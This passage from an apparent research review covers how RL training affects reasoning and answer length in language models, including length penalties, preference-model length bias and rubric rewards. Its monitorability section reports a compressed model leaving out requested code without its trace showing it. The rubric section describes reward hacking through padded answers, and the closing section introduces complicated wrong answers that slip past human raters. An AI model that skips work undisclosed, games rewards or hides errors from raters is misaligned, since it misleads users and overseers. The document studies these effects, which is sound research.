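They tested the method on three Qwen3 models already trained to reason, whereas the first experiment used a base model. The table gives averages over three AIME tests, GPQA and a programming benchmark.

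| Model | Thinking tokens: original | After GRPO | After editing | Accuracy: original | After GRPO | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 | 16,739 | 12,545 | 71.8% | 71.5% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 | 13,365 | 10,572 | 63.6% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 | 13,238 | 10,979 | 80.8% | 78.7% | 79.8% |

Editing removed 22–28% of the thinking tokens and left accuracy about the same. On a sample of AIME problems, most of the reduction was in the text after the first correct answer. At least roughly a quarter of these models' reasoning was evidently not needed for their accuracy, once training had taught them where to stop.

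The experiment gives less evidence about why the text was there. Ordinary GRPO slightly shortened these models' reasoning, so there was no growth for the editing to prevent. The length comparison also favours editing, because Wei and colleagues chose the editing checkpoint by how short the reasoning had become but generally took the others after 100 steps.

Stopping the reasoning at the first right answer, without searching for a suitable sentence to stop at, lowered accuracy. It also made the final responses longer, perhaps because the model had to finish its reasoning there.

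### Scoring each segment separately

Lee and colleagues address the same problem by assigning credit separately to each part of a response. Their method, DASH, splits a trace wherever the model commits to an answer, for instance by writing "the answer is". A segment that ends in a right answer gets a positive advantage, and one that ends in a wrong answer gets a negative one. When the model finds the right answer and then abandons it, training can therefore reinforce the segment that reached the answer and discourage the later one that led away from it.

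Repeated confirmations earn less and less. The credit for a segment that ends in a right answer is multiplied by

$$d = \max(\gamma^{k}, \gamma_{\min})$$

where *k* is the number of right answers in a row just before it. With γ = 0.5, the first right answer gets full credit, the next confirmation half and the one after that a quarter, down to a fixed minimum.

Adding the method to Dr. GRPO raised the Nvidia model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The model abandoned an approach 41% less often, but its average response length barely changed, rising by 0.03%.

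A likely reason is that repeated confirmations still earn positive credit under DASH, however small, whereas stopping scores better under rollout editing. Lee and colleagues also turned off an extra penalty on long wrong segments when they combined DASH with Dr. GRPO. Finer credit assignment can evidently change how a model uses its tokens without reducing how many it uses.

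## What happens when training penalises length?

Training with a length penalty tests whether a model needs its extra text. If responses get shorter and accuracy holds, the model didn't need the text it dropped. In one well-documented case, a moderate penalty removed 30% to 50% of a model's text on two mathematics tests and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Stronger penalties lowered it further. A loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because a rapid change in how a model writes can itself lower accuracy.

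### A discount on long right answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reduce the reward for a right answer if it is long compared with other right answers to the same question:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\dfrac{L-\mu}{s}\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

*L* is the length of the response, and *μ* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to the same question. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. As long as α is below 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. Lengths are compared only within one question, so a long solution to a hard problem is not measured against a short solution to an easy one.

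Suppose two responses are correct, at 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and α is 0.2. The mean is 2,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000, so the responses lie one standard deviation below and above the mean. σ is then 0.27 for the shorter response and 0.73 for the longer one, and their rewards are 0.95 and 0.85. Lengths of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens would produce the same two rewards, because when only two responses are correct and their lengths differ, each lies one standard deviation from the mean.

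The update for each response depends on the rest of its group, because Arora and Zanette define the advantage as the response's reward minus the average reward of the others. The table compares a group of two right and two wrong responses with a group of only the two right ones.

| Response | Reward | Advantage, group of four | Advantage, right responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | +0.66 | +0.09 |
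| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.85 | +0.54 | −0.09 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | −0.60 | |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | 0 | −0.60 | |

In the mixed group, training reinforces both correct responses, the shorter one slightly more. In the group where every response is correct, training discourages the longer one. A plain correctness reward would provide no learning signal in that second group, so the model learns only about length from it.

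GRPO's division by the standard deviation would defeat the purpose of α. In the group with only correct responses, it would turn ±0.09 into ±1, and the result would be ±1 for any other α above zero. When Arora and Zanette tried the division, length and accuracy both dropped sharply, so they left it out.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 for 100 steps on about 3,200 problems. The table gives average tokens and accuracy.

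| Penalty α | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626 (92.6%) | 4,044 (93.3%) | 13,173 (55.7%) |
| 0 | 1,346 (93.6%) | 3,340 (92.7%) | 11,725 (53.7%) |
| 0.05 | 943 (92.7%) | 3,259 (92.3%) | 10,768 (56.0%) |
| 0.1 | 813 (91.7%) | 2,824 (92.1%) | 10,893 (51.3%) |
| 0.2 | 249 (88.9%) | 1,978 (88.3%) | 9,209 (53.3%) |
| 0.4 | 106 (82.3%) | 1,719 (83.3%) | 9,832 (51.3%) |

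Responses got shorter even without a length penalty (α = 0), so that setting is the fair baseline. Compared with it, α = 0.1 cut tokens by a further 40% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 1.9 points, and by 15% on MATH-500, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points there mean little.

The reductions in length were largest on easy questions. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model checked its answer using blocks, fingers, the number line, the axioms of arithmetic and a line of Python. After training with α = 0.4, its reasoning was three sentences long.

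For the same model, Zhai and colleagues' truncation test measured redundancy at 67.5% on GSM8K and 61.3% on MATH-500. Training with α = 0.1 shortened responses by 50% on GSM8K and 30% on MATH-500 relative to the model before training, and accuracy fell by about a point on each. With α = 0.2, responses shrank by 85% and 51%, but accuracy fell by about four and five points. A slower or longer run might have removed more text without lowering accuracy. Arora and Zanette suspect that α = 0.4 hurt accuracy partly because responses shrank too fast for the model to adapt.

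### Why wrong answers can keep growing

The two wrong responses in the first table earn the same reward, although one is five times as long as the other. If a model is stuck, a longer attempt might still be correct and earn at least 0.8, and if it is wrong, it earns no less than a short wrong answer would.

In a run reported in *Residual Advantage*, Chen and Pang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition-style mathematics with a cap of 12,000 tokens per response. Correct responses earned the full reward up to 8,000 tokens and steadily less beyond that, falling to half at 10,000. Incorrect responses earned zero at any length. Correct responses lengthened during training but on average stayed below about 4,000 tokens. Incorrect ones grew much faster and later averaged mostly between 9,000 and 12,000.

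The penalty does not explain why the right responses stayed short, since most of them were probably well below the 8,000 tokens at which it begins. Harder problems and the token cap also help make wrong responses longer than right ones. Still, the run shows that wrong responses can grow almost to the cap when the reward ignores their length. GRPO's division by response length did not cause this growth, because Chen and Pang averaged the loss over all tokens in the batch. However, they report lengths from only one run, in which a second model's guidance also adjusted the credit for individual tokens.

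*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, by Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, reports a failed attempt to replicate a method that samples 16 responses to each question and trains only on the 8 shortest. The method's inventors reported that it shortens responses, but two models trained with it wrote longer responses than they did when trained without length control. Nohara and colleagues suspect this happened because the filter removes long wrong responses from the update, so training never makes them less likely.

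One could penalize wrong answers for length too. The adaptive length penalty (ALP), which Nohara and colleagues also tested, does this:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{right}] - \beta\,L\,\max\!\left(\text{acc},\,\tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

The first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *acc* is the share of the *G* responses to the question that are right, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because a short wrong answer now gets a higher reward than a long one, a model that is unlikely to solve a question maximises its reward by stopping early. ALP limits this by weakening the penalty on questions that the model rarely solves. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found training can be more stable when the length penalty applies only to right answers, but that nobody had established why. The incentive to stop early could be part of the reason.

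### A peak at intermediate length

Long responses tend to be wrong even when they are well below the length limit. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this tendency to be stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models fine-tuned on examples. If length itself caused all of these errors, accuracy should keep rising as the length penalty increases.

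Nohara and colleagues tested length penalties in the comparison described earlier, training many versions of three small models. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. Versions with very strong penalties also did worse than the best one. Another of the models had a similar peak on two programming tests.

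The pattern persisted when the evaluation's response limit was doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so truncation does not explain the decline at long lengths. Strongly penalized models also process fewer tokens per training step, but this is unlikely to explain their worse performance, because they still did worse when every version got the same computing time.

Nohara and colleagues drew 16 or 64 responses per problem and found that the most common answer kept getting more accurate as responses got longer, even as single responses got less accurate. An invented example with two problems and ten responses to each shows how this can happen.

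| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Single responses right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 9 right | 3 right, 5 agree on one wrong answer | 60% | 1 of 2 |
| Longer reasoning | 6 right, the rest all differ | 4 right, the rest all differ | 50% | 2 of 2 |

With longer reasoning, the model no longer keeps giving the same wrong answer to problem B, so the right one comes out ahead with only four votes. But it also gives the right answer to problem A less often. Nohara and colleagues measured how much the answers varied by the share of responses that differ from the most common answer, and this share rose at long lengths. In three of the four cases they show in detail, it was also high at short lengths, where the model had not yet settled on any answer.

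Longer reasoning can therefore still improve the result of a vote over many sampled responses, even after it has stopped improving individual responses. The study does not establish why the scatter increases. Models could be finding a right answer and then abandoning it, or making other kinds of late error.

The peak does not always appear. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, two of the models kept improving over the whole range of lengths, one from 27.4% to 35.6% and the other from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that even the versions of these models with the longest responses were below the best length for such problems. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty also did at least as well as the best penalized one.

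Since the best length varies with the problem, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, estimate it separately for each question during training. They assume that the lengths of all responses and of the right ones each follow a bell curve, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂. If the right ones vary less, accuracy is highest at

$$L^{\star} = \frac{s_1^2\,\mu_2 - s_2^2\,\mu_1}{s_1^2 - s_2^2}$$

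*SmartThinker* penalizes only right answers that are longer than the length at which a response is most likely to be right. The penalty is never strong enough to give a right answer a negative advantage. If all responses average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000, and the right ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500, the best length is about 3,700 tokens. This is shorter than the average right response because right answers are less common among long responses. The method cut response length by up to 52.6% while accuracy improved.

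Under that last rule, the penalty vanishes when every response in a group is correct. But Arora and Zanette's reward still favours shorter responses to such questions, where the most text is probably unnecessary.

### What long training traces can add

A length penalty that looks harmless on familiar problems may hurt performance on unfamiliar ones. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to solve polynomial equations, under token caps from 128 to 4,096. They then tested it on new equations and on arithmetic expressions with mixed operations, a kind of problem it had not trained on.

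On equations, raising the cap above 256 tokens brought no clear improvement. On the unfamiliar arithmetic, accuracy kept rising with the cap used in training, even when every model could write up to 4,096 tokens in the test. The low-cap models therefore did not fail simply because they ran out of tokens.

The training curves suggest why. Under the two lowest length caps, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then climbed just as responses suddenly got shorter. The model had learned to answer with little intermediate reasoning. Under the highest cap, responses grew longer throughout training. Both approaches worked on equations, but answering with little reasoning apparently transferred less well to other problems.

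Xue and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, which one can check on a small example. Take three positions, 0, 1 and 2, and a rule that moves each to the next and sends 2 back to 0. The training data show that 0 goes to 1 and 1 goes to 2, but not where 2 goes. A model that answers in one step can fit the data while sending 2 anywhere. If the model must instead reach its answer by repeating the same step four times, the only rule it can produce that fits the data is the true one, which sends 2 to 0. Repetition can thus rule out solutions that fit the training data by accident.

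A similar effect appeared in looped Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly instead of writing out their reasoning. On a synthetic retrieval task, accuracy on familiar inputs was almost perfect with about 2 repetitions, while accuracy on unfamiliar inputs kept improving up to about 44.

The language-model experiment used one small model, easy problems and very low caps. It is evidence that a model can fail to learn a general method if it never has room to develop one, but not that a model writing 10,000 tokens would lose anything by writing 5,000. *Correct, Concise and Complete* took models that could already reason at length and trained them to be brief, using only mathematics problems. Their responses also got shorter on science, programming and long-document tasks, with minimal loss of accuracy.

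The two results are compatible if long reasoning matters mainly while a model is learning its methods. Ring-Zero's developers first let traces grow, then trained the model on shortened ones. To my knowledge, no experiment has varied this order while holding everything else constant.

### Do shorter traces reveal less?

Developers and safety researchers read reasoning traces to find out why a model acted as it did. Monitorability is how well this works. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties as one reason monitorability may decline, because they encourage models to compress their reasoning. Compressed reasoning could omit information that a monitor needs.

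Experimenters often use hints to test whether a model's trace shows what influenced its answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question, once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace discloses the hint's influence.

In the LessWrong post *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, Feron and a co-author (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model on mathematics problems with Arora and Zanette's reward. They then ran the hint test on 5,000 MMLU questions. Disclosure increased, and the more a model's mathematics responses had shrunk, the more often its traces cited the hint as a reason for the answer.

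This result contradicts Arora and Zanette, who, according to the post, found that penalties reduce disclosure. The results differ because the two tests defined disclosure differently. The earlier test searched traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The new one used a judge model to check whether the hint served as a reason in the trace. If the model writes that the professor favours A but that it should think for itself, the trace counts as disclosure under the earlier test but not under the new one.

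Feron and a co-author closely reproduced the earlier results when they applied the keyword test to Arora and Zanette's models, but with the stricter test, disclosure rose with the length penalty. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the rates considerably.

The strict definition is better for judging whether a trace gives the real reason for an answer. But a monitor can also use a bare mention, since it shows that the hint was there and that the model noticed it. If mentions become rarer while admissions become more common, monitoring gets worse in one respect and better in another.

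Shorter traces explain only part of the increase in hint disclosure. Even before training, short traces disclosed hints more often than long ones, so a model that only learned to write shorter traces would have a higher disclosure rate. Feron and a co-author estimated this effect by applying the original model's disclosure rate at each length to the new distribution of lengths. For the most strongly penalised model, this left about 59% of the increase unexplained. However, the comparison covers only questions on which a model switched its answer, and training may change which questions those are.

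In the same experiment, training with a length penalty also made Qwen3-4B less accurate at counting the spelling errors in a long text that contained only one. Before training, it checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had looked at whole paragraphs instead of individual words.

In a programming task, the most compressed model was supposed to return a complete file but often left out code that did not need changing. A judge model could not tell from the trace that the code would be left out. When the experimenters rearranged the file so that the later code needed changing, the model included it. The model was skipping the tedious part of the request without disclosing it, and a hint test would not detect this.

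These models are small, and the strongest penalty still left about 15% of the original length. OpenAI's evidence from larger models is also mixed. In two of its training runs, monitorability held up on average, but on some tasks that needed little reasoning, traces got shorter and monitorability fell.

### Effort settings in current models

Companies now also let users choose how much a model reasons. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared several developers' documentation in May 2026. Anthropic offers an effort setting, and the model decides for each request whether and how long to reason. The setting is coarse, and users cannot predict exactly when the model will reason.

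The companies disclose different amounts of their models' reasoning. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a request used but shows only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic can return the reasoning or a summary of it, but its Fable and Mythos models omit both by default. Google displays the reasoning in its developer console.

Customers can use a token count to work out what a task costs at each setting, but not whether the extra tokens at a higher setting were needed. They can estimate that by comparing accuracy across settings. For example, Ring-Zero's developers published both token counts and accuracy for its three modes. Finding out which part of a trace was unnecessary requires the full text, and the truncation test also requires the ability to cut the trace and have the model continue from there.

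## Why do answers lengthen when human preferences set the reward?

Answers lengthen under preference training mainly because reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores. People choose the longer of two answers only slightly more often than the shorter one, but a reward model trained on their choices can turn this slight preference into a strong correlation between length and score. Reinforcement learning then makes answers longer. The growth also depends on the training prompts. In a 2026 experiment that kept the algorithm fixed, training with a reward model produced longer answers than training with a verifier when the prompts were open-ended, but not when they were mathematics problems.

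Studies of this effect involve human raters, reward models and judge models, which differ in how much they favour length. Researchers often use judge models in place of human raters to label data or test the trained model.

### From a slight preference to a strong correlation

Human raters have a small bias towards longer answers. In the comparisons analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Singhal, Xu and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that human raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time for WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions at length. Raters may prefer a longer answer because it contains more useful information, but also because they take length as a sign of quality or miss the answer's mistakes.

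A reward model gives each answer *y* a score *R*. Its training fits the scores to the raters' choices through

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{R(y_1)}}{e^{R(y_1)} + e^{R(y_2)}}$$

A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with answer length even when length predicts human choices poorly. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 56% of pairs, and the reward model learns no other pattern from their choices. The best fit then scores the longer answer 0.24 higher in every pair, so the score depends on length alone even though raters chose the shorter answer 44% of the time.

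Real reward models also learn other patterns, but length is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and that the more confident a prediction was, right or wrong, the more often it favoured the longer answer. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar correlation in the scores that a reward model trained on human preferences gave to 4,000 responses.

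Optimization can then magnify the bias. If a KL penalty of strength β keeps the model close to a reference model π_ref, the best possible policy, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues state it in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), is

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *x* is the prompt. Singhal and colleagues used a β of 0.04. At that setting, a score difference of 0.24 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by *e*⁶, or about 400. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the best policy would give the longer one 99.8% of the time, although raters preferred it only 56% of the time. Training usually stops short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction. A verifier gives two correct answers the same reward, so it creates no such difference between them.

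### The 2023 experiments

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings. Only one, WebGPT, used human raters. The Stack setting took its preferences from upvotes on technical questions. In RLCD, a language model was prompted to write better and worse answers, and each answer was labeled according to its prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
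| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, "A Long Way to Go" sorted answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Length explained nearly all of the reward gain on WebGPT and most of it on RLCD, but less than half on Stack, where answers were already near the length limit. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths of answers from before and after training barely overlapped, which left few bands for direct comparison. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together,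 the share of the gain not due to length on WebGPT was 15% instead of 2%.

The last row of the table comes from runs that replaced the reward model with a score for closeness to a target length. Judge models compared the resulting answers with the starting model's, and the win rates nearly matched those of ordinary PPO.

Another comparison suggests that the judges did not simply prefer longer answers. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must therefore have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and so led the model towards more descriptive answers.

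They also tested the causal chain more directly by removing preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and judges preferred these to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. The length bias in the data was evidently a cause of the growth in this setting.

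Balancing worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance, so it had apparently learned little from the human ratings apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model can evidently favour length even when the training pairs do not, perhaps because longer answers more often have other features that it scores highly.

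According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek took a similar precaution by keeping chosen and rejected answers at comparable lengths across the 66,000 preference pairs for its helpfulness reward model. DeepSeek-V3, rather than human raters, labeled the pairs. The reward model scored only the final summary, so it did not directly reward longer reasoning. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because it found that longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

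### Do raters, reward models and judges agree about length?

In ordinary preference data, longer answers often contain more information, so the data cannot show whether people like length itself. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model make answers wordier while trying to keep everything else the same. Reward models and judge models preferred the wordier version about 60% of the time.

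They made similar pairs for four other features: list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average across all five, human raters slightly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 between feature and choice), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). These averages do not give the human preference for length alone, but the judge models differed from human raters most on length and vagueness.

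*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that judge models favoured longer answers in creative writing and agreed with people less often when people had preferred the shorter answer. Replacing human raters with a judge model can therefore strengthen a length bias in the data.

However, reward models do not always favour length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of answers to grade-school mathematics questions while keeping correctness the same. An older reward model scored verbose answers higher, but some recent ones overcorrected and scored them lower.

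### The same training with a verifier and a reward model

Most comparisons between verifiable and preference rewards change the prompts, the algorithm and the reward together. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used one PPO recipe and varied only the prompts and the reward. In each main run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts.

The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. A rule-based verifier checked the mathematics answers, and a small judge model compared the final answers to the questions from many subjects with the known ones. In the other runs, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the whole response without a reference answer.

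The recipe leaves out several pressures on length described earlier. It has no KL penalty and gives every token in a batch equal weight. It also sets PPO's λ to 1, so lengthening a wrong response does not reduce the penalty on its earlier tokens. The loss is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in length between runs.

On MATH-500, median response length after training was between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, close to the base model's 466. Using a verifier or a reward model to set the reward made little difference. Lengths varied much more on the open-ended prompts in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The table gives median lengths in tokens.

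| Training prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 668 | 613 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 434–440 | 734 |
| Many subjects | Answer check by a judge model | 434–440 | 740 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 400 | 698 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 528 | – |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 665 | 892 |
| Chat | Reward model | 729 | 970 |

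Replacing the verifier with the reward model made open-ended answers slightly shorter when training used the mathematics prompts, but about 90 tokens longer on AlpacaEval when it used the questions from many subjects. With the reward model fixed, answers lengthened steadily from 400 tokens to 729 as the training prompts became more open-ended.

A reward model lengthens answers only if the prompts leave room for longer answers to score higher. A mathematics solution can be complete in a few hundred tokens, after which more text may add little to its score. Travel advice has no clear end point, because another suggestion or explanation can make the answer look more helpful.

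The experiment did not train on chat prompts with rewards from a verifier, because a verifier cannot score chat requests that have no reference answer. It therefore cannot show whether training on chat prompts would also lengthen answers under a reward that does not favour length.

Whether trained models write longer answers than the base model depends on the test. On AlpacaEval, answers to open-ended prompts were about a third shorter in tokens after verifier training, and only the run trained entirely on chat exceeded the base model. On Arena-Hard, the median length rose in every run listed, including those with a verifier, but the mean fell below the base model's 1,444 tokens in all of them. The base model is an awkward reference on Arena-Hard because a quarter of its responses ran to the 4,096-token limit. The order of the trained models by length is more informative, and it is the same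 on both tests.

The extra length explains only part of the better scores. A judge model preferred the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval answers to reference answers 68.8% of the time, compared with 30.8% for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. Correcting for length changed these figures to 61.2% and 29.9%. A second judge model also ranked the chat-trained model higher. But no human raters took part, so the results do not show how much people would value the longer answers.

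The experiment also provides little evidence about the long reasoning that R1-Zero developed. Yin and colleagues used a small model without a separate thinking mode, trained it for 60 rounds and capped responses at 3,072 tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 6 to 9 points with almost no change in length, so the runs did not reproduce R1-Zero's growth. They cannot show whether a reward model would lengthen a reasoning trace of many thousands of tokens more or less than a verifier would.

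### How much longer do answers get?

Two other studies used the same reward model and got very different amounts of growth. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) counted thinking tokens as well as the answer. The table compares runs that trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on open-ended prompts without length control.

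| Study | Algorithm | Test | Tokens before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GRPO | Arena-Hard, mean | 1,139 → 2,374 | +108% |
| Yin and colleagues | PPO | Arena-Hard, median | 613 → 970 | +58% |
| Weng and colleagues | GSPO | Three tests, mean | 3,792 → 4,207 | +11% |

How much answers lengthen does not depend on the reward model alone. Weng and colleagues used GSPO, which held length down in some of the verifier runs described earlier. Their length totals also include thinking, so a much longer answer could raise the total by only a small percentage. The studies also differ in prompts and starting models, and none isolates the cause.

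Li and colleagues tested whether the added length was necessary by multiplying each reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the length of response *i*, and the bar marks the average length in its group. With their α of 0.33, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A response with a reward near zero gains almost nothing from being short, so the model cannot easily make up for poor answers by keeping them short.

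On Arena-Hard, ordinary GRPO lengthened Qwen3-8B's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and raised its score from 77.2 to 90.6. With rescaled rewards, the model averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8, so the higher score did not require longer answers in this case. On AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9 while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. Rescaling the rewards raised the score to 44.1, with answers averaging 859 tokens.

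Weng and colleagues used the method, called GR3, to shorten responses much further, but lost part of the quality gain. When responses were about two-thirds as long as those reached without length control, GR3 kept 75.5% of the gain on Qwen3-4B and 70.2% on GLM-4.7-Flash. These responses were about a quarter shorter than before training, whereas Li and colleagues had mostly kept length near its starting point.

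Weng and colleagues' own method kept 98% to 102% of the gain at similar lengths, so shortness itself was probably not the main problem. They attribute the difference to GR3's rescaling of rewards by length, which can reverse the ranking of responses that are close in quality. Suppose two responses have rewards of 0.80 and 0.78, and the better one is 20% longer than average while the other is 20% shorter. Rescaling changes their rewards to about 0.57 and 0.62, so training reinforces the worse response. Weng and colleagues' method uses quality alone to choose which responses to reinforce, then gives the shorter ones among them a bonus.

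Penalizing length can also change an answer's confidence and accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. Responses became shorter, but expressed more confidence and were less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to another feature that the reward model scores highly. A length penalty may also remove expressions of doubt simply because they take up tokens, even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's score.

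### Rubrics that reward adding more

Some recent training replaces the single preference score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A judge model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect, but it can favour length in another way.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. Items that rewarded including something, such as a particular fact or a safety warning, made up 90.2% of the rubric weight, while items that checked for errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%.

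A rubric might have ten equally weighted items, nine that ask for particular content and one that penalizes irrelevant text. Adding a paragraph that satisfies two more content items raises the reward by 0.2, and still raises it by 0.1 even if the paragraph incurs the penalty for irrelevant text.

Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. The weighted share of presence items that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the same measure for error and unwanted-content items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When answers to the same prompt were compared across stages of training, longer ones tended to satisfy more presence items, but length had no clear relation to the other items.

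Three strong judge models then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they rated overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

Medical answers became 4.1 times as long when GPT-4o mini checked the rubric during training and 2.8 times as long with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the growth may therefore come from grading mistakes, but a judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward the model for adding more. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for the role of presence items as correlational. Training with a rubric that gives more weight to errors and irrelevant text would test that role directly.

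## Does complexity help a model hide errors from human raters?

In principle it can, because if a rater's approval sets the reward and complicated answers make mistakes harder to find, training favours complicated wrong answers over plain wrong ones. In the best-known experiment with human evaluators, people approved more wrong answers after training than before. However, the experiment did not isolate complexity as the cause, and its set-up left the model little chance of learning to do one of the two tasks correctly.

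### Why a seller wastes a buyer's time

The idea comes from economics. Sellers as a group gain when prices are tedious to compare, because buyers who compare less pay more. A single seller's reason for making shopping difficult is harder to explain. Ellison and Wolitzky (2012) give two explanations in *A search cost model of obfuscation*.

In their model, several sellers offer the same product. Some buyers know every price, and the others must visit a seller to learn one. A visit takes an unavoidable time τ plus an extra time *t* that the seller chooses and the buyer cannot see in advance. A contractor might talk for an hour before quoting a price, or a bank might spread its fees over a long document. A buyer who has spent a total time *t*₀ and found a best price *p*₀ visits another seller if

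$$V(p_0) > \mathbb{E}\left[g(t_0 + \tau + t) - g(t_0)\right]$$

where *V* is the expected gain from one more quote and *g* is the total cost of the time spent searching.

In the first explanation, search costs are assumed to be convex, meaning each further hour costs the buyer more than the last. Suppose the total cost in dollars is ten times the square of the hours spent. After a one-hour visit, another hour costs $30. After a two-hour visit, it costs $50. A buyer who expects to save $40 elsewhere therefore leaves a seller who took one hour but stays with one who took two.

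This gives every seller a reason to add delay. If the highest price in the market is below the monopoly price, a seller charging it can raise its price slightly and add just enough delay to keep its visitors. The highest price therefore rises to the monopoly level. Ellison and Wolitzky prove that this happens even if the cost of an hour rises only slightly.

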